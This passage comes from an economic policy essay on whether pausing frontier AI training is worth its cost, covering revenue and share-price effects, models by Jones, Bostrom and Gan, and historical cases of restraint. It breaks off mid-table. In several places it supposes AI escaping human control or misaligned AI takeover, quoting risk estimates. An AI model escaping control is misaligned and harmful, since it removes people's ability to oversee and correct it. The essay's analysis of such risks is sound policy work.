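Sales kept growing through these months. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half from about $11.5 billion in the second quarter to the third, and OpenAI expected its own to keep growing. This is good evidence that a company can stop training for a few weeks without losing existing customers, but weak evidence about a long pause, because a delayed model reduces sales months later, when customers would have been using it.

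Anthropic's possible loss is modest. If a six-week delay pushed all its future sales back by six weeks, at October's pace of growth it would lose about $1.2 billion in revenue a month until growth slowed. This is an upper estimate, since much of the growth comes from customers adopting models they already have. The day after Amodei mentioned the delay, the company's shares closed a third above their listing price, although AI shares were recovering generally.

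### Share prices after the calls to slow down

Amodei called for a slower pace on Saturday 12 September. On Monday Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 11%. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said that the company would not go public in 2026, which hurt SoftBank directly and could have worried other investors. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned the week before, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future.

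Even if the calls caused the entire fall, it would reflect a somewhat higher chance of a pause, not the full cost of one. Amodei had also not asked for a complete stop. For example, if investors thought a pause would cut chipmakers' value by 56%, as in the two-year model, and the calls raised its probability by five percentage points, chip shares would fall by 2.8%, close to Nvidia's actual fall. A smaller expected loss and a larger rise in probability would also fit a 3% fall, so one day's prices are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

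The fall did not last, and Nvidia closed at a record high in October. President Trump had rejected a slowdown, which probably reassured investors. Analysts also expected little damage to the companies' business, because existing models would keep serving customers. "There's not going to be a material slowdown," said Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. The midterm elections were the only event behind the larger fall in November that had much to do with restraint, and investors' main worry about them was limits on data centres. Such limits would be a different kind of restraint, since they could also stop companies from running the models they already have.

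### Who would gain from a freeze

A company that holds back alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, as 80,000 Hours points out. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage and may protect the leading companies. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation, control its form and so "prevent competition". The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks whether American antitrust law would allow the leading companies to restrict production together. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

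Developers of frontier models lose 69% of their value in the two-year model, more than any other group, which seems to contradict this suspicion. But a leader could gain on its smaller rivals and still be worth far less than if nobody had paused. A freeze would protect its current sales and spare it the cost of training, but investors value these companies mostly for the much larger profits they hope to see later. A leader's managers might accept that loss if they feared falling behind, or if they believed their own warnings about AI.

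The rules of a pause determine how much it protects the leaders. The investor's scenario restricts only data centres above a threshold tied to the best AI released in 2026, so smaller companies could keep training until they caught up. Competition would then push prices down. American companies might also lose sales to foreign rivals that did not pause, although ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies would not necessarily win the revenue that American ones lost. The hardwired pause would protect the leaders more, because regulators could set the new chips to run only approved models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede that developers "could become privileged monopolists" unless governments limit their power over prices.

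Most of a monopolist's extra profit would be a transfer from its customers. But higher prices would also lead some customers to use AI less, which would be a cost to society. This loss would be largest in a long freeze, which depends on wide use of existing models to make up for the lack of new ones. Governments could auction the right to supply approved models, as the Federal Trade Commission's staff proposed for CFC permits, or require the models' owners to license them to competitors at a regulated price.

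## When giving up growth is worth it

Estimates of the cost of a pause range from a few hundred billion dollars to several years of American output. Whether a pause is worth the cost depends on how much danger it would remove. Economists have started to compare the cost with the reduction in danger, focusing mostly on existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

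### Trading extinction risk for income

The best-known comparison is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024) by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In its simplest version, society chooses only how many years to run an AI that makes income grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

Whether giving up growth is worth it depends heavily on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, γ. If one person has twice the income of another, an extra dollar is worth 1/2^γ as much to the richer person, which is half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. If γ is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as income grows.

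Jones sets the value of a year of life at about six times what an average American consumes in a year ($250,000 against $40,000). Call this ratio v. Another year of AI raises income by the growth rate g but puts everyone's life at risk with probability δ, so it is worth having as long as

δ × v < g

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, society should keep the AI running until v reaches 10. Richer people gain less from extra money and lose more by dying, so v rises with income. If c is income as a multiple of today's, v is 6 + ln c when γ is 1, so income must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. When γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, so a 57% rise is enough.

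| Curvature (γ) | Years to run the AI | Income at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit on v falls to 5. Since v is already 6, society should never switch the AI on, whichever curvature is right. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

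Under the same rule, the acceptable risk depends heavily on the growth forecast. At today's incomes, AI that adds 10 percentage points to growth justifies a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%. AI that adds 0.1 points, as the CBO expects, justifies about 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000. But as Jones points out, AI that adds more growth is probably also more dangerous.

Poorer people have more reason to accept a risk of extinction in exchange for growth. When γ is 2, someone with half the average American income values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. That person would want to keep running the AI even at a 2% yearly risk, but the average American would not. Jones uses American figures, but extinction would kill everyone, and most people in the world are poorer than Americans.

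### Infinite income and longer lives

Jones also asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking to get AI permanently. Without AI, income grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest acceptable risk.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income at once | Infinite income, death rate halved |
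|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite income justifies at most a 7.1% risk of extinction. On Jones's scale, an average American's well-being is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so unlimited wealth adds only a sixth. If income would otherwise stand still, that gain justifies a risk of up to one in seven, about 14%. Ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk at Jones's discount rate. When γ is 1, well-being has no ceiling, and infinite income is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, which is one reason to assume a higher γ.

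Longer lives matter more than money in this model because an extra year of life does not lose value the way an extra dollar does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years. After discounting, a person's future is then worth about 67 years instead of 50, so accepting a 25% chance of losing it breaks even before counting any gain in income. Longer lives account for most of the 29% in the table. The strongest economic argument for rapid AI development is therefore medical, and it depends on AI extending lives. Jones assumes the halved death rate to see what would follow.

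He also leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower. He says his calculations apply once further delay would no longer make AI safer, so they are not enough to determine whether a pause is worthwhile.

### What to spend on reducing the risk

In his next paper, Jones assumed that AI will be developed and asked how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a statistical life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

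1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to each person. American GDP per head is about $85,000, so this is more than a year's output. The sum is large because it buys a better chance of all the years a person has left, perhaps 40. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could spread the payment at 5% to 10% of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it threatened.

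Willingness to pay is an upper limit on what is worth spending, since the money may not remove the whole risk. In Jones's central case, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

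| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable, instead of half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, instead of half | 7.2% |
| Value of a life $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

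Jones then ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. Spending nothing is best, for example, if the total risk is only 0.1% or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the central case.

Even 1% of American GDP is about $320 billion a year, and the Year 2000 repairs never took more than about 0.35%. Nobody knows whether that much money could buy a proportionate amount of safety, and Jones had no data on the question. He told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is. His calculation is more convincing as an argument that people should be willing to pay a lot than as a guide to how much to spend.

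### Adopting a technology while learning about it

In Jones's model, society knows the odds of disaster. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes a society that does not know whether a new technology is disastrous but can find out over time. Each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to one that improves faster. If the new technology proves harmful, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

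Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disastrous technology reveals itself at a rate of 20% a year. One sector would gain $10 million a year by switching. If a disaster comes, it has a 50% chance of being stuck, which would cost it $400 million. The expected loss in the first year is

50% × 20% × 50% × $400 million = $20 million

so the sector should wait. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. After about five and a half years the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to 25%, the expected loss falls to $10 million, and switching starts to pay. A sector that would lose $800 million should wait nearly ten years. Adoption therefore starts slowly in the safest sectors and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

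Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should usually be adopted more slowly, because they assume that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. At a 5% discount rate, harm that starts at $1 million a year has a present value of $33 million if it grows by 2% a year and $100 million if it grows by 4%. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

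Without regulation, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this, and if governments cannot set them, temporarily banning AI in the most dangerous sectors might help. Such a ban would limit the use of AI, whereas a pause in training would limit its development. Limits on use are better suited to dangers such as disinformation, which depend on where people apply AI, than to the danger that a company loses control of a model during development.

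Their case for waiting assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If problems show up only when the technology is used, people learn nothing by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both with and without use. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that cannot be scaled back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society if the technology turns out well or suffer less if it turns out badly.

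They conclude that the safest policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. For instance, the regulator might let a company double its computing power each year but freeze the limit after a serious accident. A company that chooses to stay below the cap probably knows something worrying, so its caution helps society too. A tax, by contrast, could discourage expansion even when the regulator considers it safe.

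In the model, a speed limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows or wants. Among policies that do so, it is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. That could reassure investors who doubt that governments would lift a pause when it was no longer needed. But the model has only one company and no foreign rivals, and it does not determine how high the limit should be.

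### Whether slow growth prolongs the danger

Restraint could also increase the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that most comparisons of growth and risk wrongly assume that halting technological progress is safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, progress can lower the risk by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for more safety.

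State risk is the risk people face every year that a technology exists. Transition risk comes from inventing something new. Suppose an existing way of making viruses carries a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction until researchers develop a reliable defence, which is 50 years of progress away. The total risk is about 5%. If research goes half as fast, the danger lasts 100 years and the total is nearly 10%. If research stops, extinction eventually becomes almost certain. A transition risk, such as a 1% chance of disaster when someone builds a new kind of AI, is the same whether that happens in 2030 or 2040, unless people use the extra time to make it safer.

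In "Existential Risk and Growth", Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell predict that risk rises and then falls as societies grow richer. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea in economics that inequality or pollution follows a similar path. Faster growth might make the next few years more dangerous but bring the safer period sooner. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

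Critics of an earlier version questioned whether richer societies would choose safety. Carl Shulman, whose comment a reader quoted under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that the paper treats safety policy as one decision made by the whole world. Competing countries may each take risks they would reject if they decided together. The philosopher David Thorstad argued, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, that the worst dangers probably come from technology rather than consumption, so growing richer need not reduce them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the favourable result fails if countries do not coordinate or if an AI's values become fixed early.

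The argument that growth reduces risk is strongest against slowing all technology at once. A pause in frontier AI would leave vaccine research and most other protective work running, though perhaps more slowly than if AI had sped it up. The argument is also stronger if people already face a lot of risk. A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pointed out that if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high, faster growth means reaching the peak sooner. For people who expect most of the danger to come from future AI, waiting at today's level of technology is fairly safe.

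### Launching later

In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered when to launch superintelligence, judging only by the interests of people alive now. In his simplest model, the choice is between launching and never launching, and launching is worth a chance of catastrophe as high as about 96%. The figure is so high because he assumes that superintelligence could greatly extend lives. If it cut the yearly chance of death to 1 in 1,400, people could expect about 1,400 more years, so someone with 40 years left would gain on average even if the launch had only a 3% chance of success.

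He does not recommend launching at a 96% risk, because waiting can make the launch safer. The rest of the paper adds the chance to delay, discounting and the declining value of extra gains, and some of these favour longer waits. A simplified version of the choice shows what matters. Suppose the launch now has a probability P of killing everyone, a year of safety research would cut that by an amount s, and a fraction m of people would die of other causes while waiting. Another year's wait is worthwhile if

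s > m × (1 − P)

About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If launching AI carries a 20% risk, waiting a year is worthwhile only if research cuts that risk by at least 0.6 percentage points in that time. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait about ten years, until the risk is down to 7%. If it removes only a fiftieth, they should launch at once, even at 20% risk.

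Bostrom acknowledges that old and sick people gain most from an early launch of superintelligence. He also accepts that a medical breakthrough made without it, such as a treatment that slows ageing by 90%, could justify waiting as long as 50 years. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and that omission favours an early launch.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines what safety research would have to achieve. His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts. Without limits, this transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. A regulator promises to cap the monthly risk and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, because a rival might catch up.

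To meet the cap, safety research has to reduce the danger from the final model 57-fold, which means halving it almost six times. Even if all of the company's computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the permitted 12-month delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet the cap within that time.

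He proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. For a year, the company spends all its computing power on safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as he assumes. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

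Two and a half years without sales would be very hard for a company with Anthropic's debts and commitments. Gan's model does not include the company's finances, and it assumes that computing power keeps growing throughout. If investors stopped paying for new data centres during the year of learning, the company could not catch up so easily.

In Gan's model, the pauses that cost the least also reduce danger the least. Gan assumes that a company learns something about safety by observing its models in use, even without dedicated research. If the company gave all its computing power to customers for a year, the extra sales would help cover the cost of the pause. It would learn about safety at half its usual rate, and the later danger would fall by about 40%. If it instead moved its research chips to safety work and left customers with their usual share, the danger would fall by almost 90%.

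Gan takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, which chose them by judgement. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

### How much a pause must achieve

One way to judge a pause is by how much it would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worth its cost. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing one percentage point of risk is worth $100,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $34 trillion in total. Dividing the earlier estimates of a one-year delay's cost to the United States by $34 trillion gives the reduction needed to break even, in percentage points.

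| Estimate of AI's benefit | Cost of a one-year delay | Cut in risk needed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | $0.3 trillion | 0.01 |
| Goldman Sachs | About $3 trillion | 0.1 |
| Sytsma | $21 trillion | 0.6 |
| Growth 10 points a year faster | $180 trillion | 5 |

The last figure is too high because it leaves out the curvature of utility. Jones's assumptions give a better estimate. If income grows by 10% a year with AI and 2% without it, a one-year delay leaves people about 8% poorer in every later year. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.2 percentage points when γ is 2, or about 0.7 when γ is 1. If AI would also halve the death rate, these thresholds rise to about 0.7 and 1.1, because some people would die during the delay. All of these thresholds are upper limits, since a delay also gives everyone another year of life before they face the danger.

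Whether a pause could meet this test depends partly on how large the risk is. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and the AI Futures Project's figure is 75%. These are answers to different questions, but under any of them a pause would need to remove only a small part of the risk. If the total risk is 0.1%, even removing all of it would not justify giving up 10% growth, though it might justify a small loss of growth.

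A pause can also fail to reduce risk. If companies stop training for a year and do no extra safety research, the danger will be much the same when they resume. If one country pauses and a less careful rival takes the lead, the danger could increase. None of the models estimates how likely these failures are, although such failures would matter more than moderate errors in the growth forecast.

### People who do not yet exist

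The break-even figures mostly count the interests of people alive today and their immediate descendants. If humanity could survive for another million years, a one-year delay would take away about a millionth of its future. A person who cares equally about everyone who might ever live would accept the delay if it cut the risk by just 0.0001 percentage points. Opponents object that this gives almost no weight to the interests of billions of living people.

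Jones's spending estimates avoid this dispute because they are large even if future people count for nothing. A very long pause is harder to justify to someone who cares only about the living, since many people alive today would die before benefiting, and a small reduction in risk is little reason to wait.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people consider extinction much worse because nobody would be left to rebuild, and accounting for that would lower his estimates of acceptable risk.

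Putting more weight on the future usually lowers the acceptable risk of extinction in his model. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite income but no medical gains, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because longer lives would benefit every later generation and that benefit becomes enormous at such a low discount rate. Someone who thinks extinction would be worse than losing the same number of lives spread over time need not accept that gamble.

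## What the cases have in common and where AI differs

A pause can be worth its cost and still never happen, because governments have to adopt it and keep to it. The six past cases give some idea of when governments do both. The AI row uses the earlier estimates for a one-year delay in the United States, which don't adjust for what people could still do with existing models.

| Case | Was there a substitute? | Who would have captured the gains? | Cost, share of GDP | Was one country enough? | Could it be undone? |
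|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, for most uses | A few chemical companies | 0.04% a year (world) | No | Yes, but few users want to go back |
| Asteroid surveys | No product to replace | Nobody | 0.001% a year (US) | Yes | Yes |
| Year 2000 repairs | No product to replace | Nobody | 1.1% in total (US) | Mostly | Nothing to undo |
| Supersonic airliner | Slower jets | Manufacturers, airlines and passengers | Under 0.1% already spent (US); cost of the ban unknown | Yes | The law, yes; the industry, slowly |
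| Nuclear power, Germany | Coal and gas, which pollute more | Mostly people who would have breathed cleaner air | 0.1–0.25% a year | Yes | Mostly not |
| GM crops, EU | Ordinary crops and imported GM feed | Farmers, then seed companies | 0.004–0.008% a year in farm income | Yes | Yes, except for lost research |
| AI pause | Existing models, in part | Developers, chipmakers, investors and customers | 1% to over 500% of one year's GDP | Probably not | The pause, yes; a lost lead, perhaps not |

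### What went with restraint that lasted

Four of the six cases restrained an industry. The other two, the asteroid surveys and the Year 2000 repairs, took nothing away from anyone, so nobody had a reason to oppose them. Still, a low cost does not guarantee that a government will act. Congress ordered a search for smaller asteroids in 2005 but gave NASA no money for it.

In the other four cases the restraint lasted for decades or, in Germany, until the last reactor closed. It therefore succeeded in the sense that matters here, whether or not it was wise. Consumers kept most of what they had, including refrigerators, electricity and food, though flights took a few hours longer. Voters who supported any of these restraints gave up very little that they would notice.

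Few of those who would have gained from the restrained technologies had both the means and the motive to resist. DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, and private investors did not want the supersonic airliner. The main losers from Germany's reactor closures were people who would die of air pollution without knowing the cause. The German utilities are a partial exception, since they lost billions of euros in yearly sales but still could not stop the government.

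One country could act alone on sonic booms, reactor accidents and GM fields because most of the harm it feared would happen on its own territory. But CFCs released in any country thin the ozone layer worldwide, so governments needed a treaty.

A country's ability to reverse its decision had little effect on whether the restraint lasted. Europe could have approved GM crops in any year and mostly did not. Reversibility does affect how much a mistake costs, and Germany's nuclear phase-out would be unusually expensive to reverse because the owners are dismantling the reactors.

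Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, which tend to occur together. A good substitute, for example, also lowers the cost and keeps consumers content. By the better estimates, none of the four restraints cost much more than 0.3% of GDP a year, so we cannot tell from them whether a society would accept one that cost 3%.

How the cost of restraining AI compares with the cost of these remedies depends on the growth forecast. If the Congressional Budget Office's forecast is right, delaying AI by a year would cost the United States about as much as the Year 2000 repairs did. If AI would add ten percentage points to yearly growth, the same delay would cost far more than any remedy in the table.

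### Valuable technologies that nobody pursued

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks for cases of restraint where much more was at stake. It draws on AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of three technologies that people avoided or adopted slowly.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. The benefits would be 0.8% to 8% of world output, in the same range as many forecasts for AI. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have delivered Covid-19 vaccines over a month sooner, which would have saved thousands of lives and billions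 to trillions of dollars. Researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts puts the loss from restraining nuclear power in some countries at tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.

The geoengineering figure is the least certain because nobody has tried geoengineering. AI Impacts is not surprised that no country has used the technique, since it works within months or years and the damage from warming is still modest. The lack of research is harder to explain. Opponents of experiments argue that the method hasn't been proved safe, but that is partly because they have stopped the experiments. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo for years, and few support the research. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

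AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back even a very valuable technology, especially when regulators can enforce them. A drug company that violated medical ethics by infecting volunteers would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps gone out of business, and that threat would have deterred it more than a fine.

Regulators also have an incentive to be too cautious. The public blames officials for approving something harmful, gives them little credit for approving something useful, and rarely notices when they block something useful. Suppose a treatment has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of killing 100 people. Approving it would save 890 lives on average, but an official who expects blame for the deaths and no thanks for the lives saved would still reject it.

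AI might reverse this incentive. Patients who die because a vaccine was not approved do not know that it would have saved them, but investors would know within minutes that a regulator had halted AI training. Because so many savers hold AI shares, an official could expect as much blame for stopping the technology as for letting it go wrong.

AI Impacts says its biggest reason for doubt is that perhaps nobody was strongly tempted. Most of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as better health. A vaccine maker that finished two months earlier might not have earned much more, since demand was not changing quickly. Society may have passed up $1 trillion while the most any one actor could have gained was closer to $10 billion. That makes the cases weak evidence about AI, whose developers already collect large revenues and expect far more. The post also compares these sums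 with annual AI funding of about $100 billion, less than a seventh of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone plan to invest in 2026.

It gives other reasons why norms might restrain AI less. The taboo on geoengineering took hold while few people worked on it, whereas many researchers have already built careers in AI. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a norm that prevents most construction prevents most of the danger. But if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, a norm that stopped nine developers out of ten might not prevent it.

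### Abandoned technologies and the danger of counting only successes

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, collected many more examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think".

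The reasons varied widely. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons, and cost and safety worries ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. In a few cases, Maas finds genuine moral concern, treaty obligations or public pressure.

He argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones that nobody built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project would never have worked. That is probably true of some projects. A bomb as large as Teller's had no obvious military use, so giving it up was little sacrifice.

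A list of successes, like the comparison table, also can't show whether a feature helped restraint succeed, because that requires looking at the failures as well. Suppose governments tried to restrain 100 technologies and succeeded with ten, eight of which had good substitutes. If 72 of the 90 failures also had good substitutes, the share would be 80% in both groups, and there would be no evidence that substitutes helped. One such failure of restraint is the hydrogen bomb. In 1949, scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against developing it, but President Truman ordered the work to go ahead a few months later, largely because the Soviet Union might build one first.

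Maas does not expect restraining AI to be easy. Countries and companies have found it easier to drop a technology that needed years of work before it earned anything, that a single institution controlled, or that the public disliked. But companies can sell AI models at every stage of development, and several rival firms build them. Public dislike of AI is growing but has so far been aimed mostly at data centres.

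### Two much larger sacrifices

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best evidence that a country can bear a heavy cost for a long time. British ships carried 52% of the people transported as slaves across the Atlantic from 1791 to 1805, and British colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar with slave labour. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and freed the slaves in the colonies in the 1830s, and Britain spent decades pressing other countries to end their slave trades.

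*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates the cost to Britain at 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. The same share of American GDP today would be about $570 billion a year. The paper's eight cost items add up to 1.95%, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

| Source of loss | Share of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
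| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05% |

Spending made up only 0.14 percentage points of this, and most of the rest was lost trade. Merchants could move ships and money into other business, so the true loss to Britain was probably smaller. The estimate also leaves out the people the traders enslaved, and ending the trade was an enormous gain once they are counted.

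According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarises research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, the anti-slavery patrols took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak around 1850. They freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly. Parliament also paid slave owners £20 million, about 5% of GDP, to accept emancipation.

Gwee and Tan's analysis of votes in Parliament suggests that members supported the patrols mainly on principle. Kaufmann and Pape explain how principle won. The campaign's core supporters were Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England), who believed that God would punish the nation for slavery. They made up about 21% of voters after the electoral reform of 1832, and from 1835 to 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 points apart, so either party risked losing elections if it offended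 them.

After Britain banned the slave trade, rivals took its place in the market. Opponents of an AI pause fear a similar result. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Slave ships changed flags, and traders still carried about 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade until 1850. An article in Boston Review calls international treaties a lynchpin of the trade's eventual end. Kaufmann and Pape think that most of the early treaties achieved little because they did not let British warships search foreign vessels. Both views could be right if treaties worked only once someone could inspect the ships.

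Britain's campaign against the slave trade is an imperfect guide to AI. The suffering it targeted was certain and already happening, whereas the worst harms from AI are forecasts. Britain also kept the world's strongest navy while it lost sugar markets, so its rivals' gains did not threaten its survival. A country that fell behind in AI might lose military power as well as sales. Kaufmann and Pape chose the British case because it was the most expensive moral campaign they knew of. By comparison, rich countries' untied foreign aid averaged 0.23% of national income from 1975 to 1996.

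The closures of 2020 cost more in a single year. Governments shut schools, shops and borders to slow Covid-19, and by Jones's figure Americans lost about 4% of GDP. Many people had stopped travelling and eating out before governments told them to, so the orders caused only part of that loss.

Several things made the closures politically possible. Hospitals were visibly filling up, and most people expected the measures to last only weeks. Each country that closed protected its own residents straight away, whatever its neighbours did. Governments also replaced much of the lost income. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief law worth $2.2 trillion, about a tenth of GDP.

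Supporters of an AI pause would be asking people to act before AI had caused any deaths they could count, and some want the pause to last ten years. Support for the Covid-19 measures weakened much sooner. A pause after a serious AI accident would be a closer parallel to past catastrophe remedies. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Governments could act on such an accident only if it left them able to respond.

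### Pausing alone

Europe could refuse GM crops while the Americas grew them, and its consumers still got cheap meat from animals fed on soybeans grown there. But a country that pauses AI on its own could still be harmed by an AI system that escapes human control elsewhere.

Fear of losing a race can also make a government accept more danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns, by analogy with earlier arms races, that officials might tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind.

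How long a leader can safely stop depends on how its rival makes progress. AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and Brookings puts the gap at several months or more. But the project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese companies learn partly from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on another model's answers), so they would have less and less to copy after a stop.

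Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula. Let G be the gap in capability, a the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by copying. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

Suppose a follower is 100 points behind the leader, and in the first month it gains 13.2 points by copying and 3.4 by its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But as the gap narrows there is less left to copy, so 31 points remain after six months and catching up takes twelve. A follower that started at the same speed without copying, and kept it up, would need only six. Gan took the twelve-month estimate from AI Futures Project and chose the amount of copying that produces it, so his model shows how catching up could take twelve months but isn't evidence that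 it would.

Stopping for that long would not remove the danger. Gan takes the scenario from his earlier paper, adds a second country six months behind the first, and estimates the chance of a global catastrophe. The estimate depends on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes developing AI that outperforms top human experts, for example because that country can then defend against its rival's AI.

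| Policy | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
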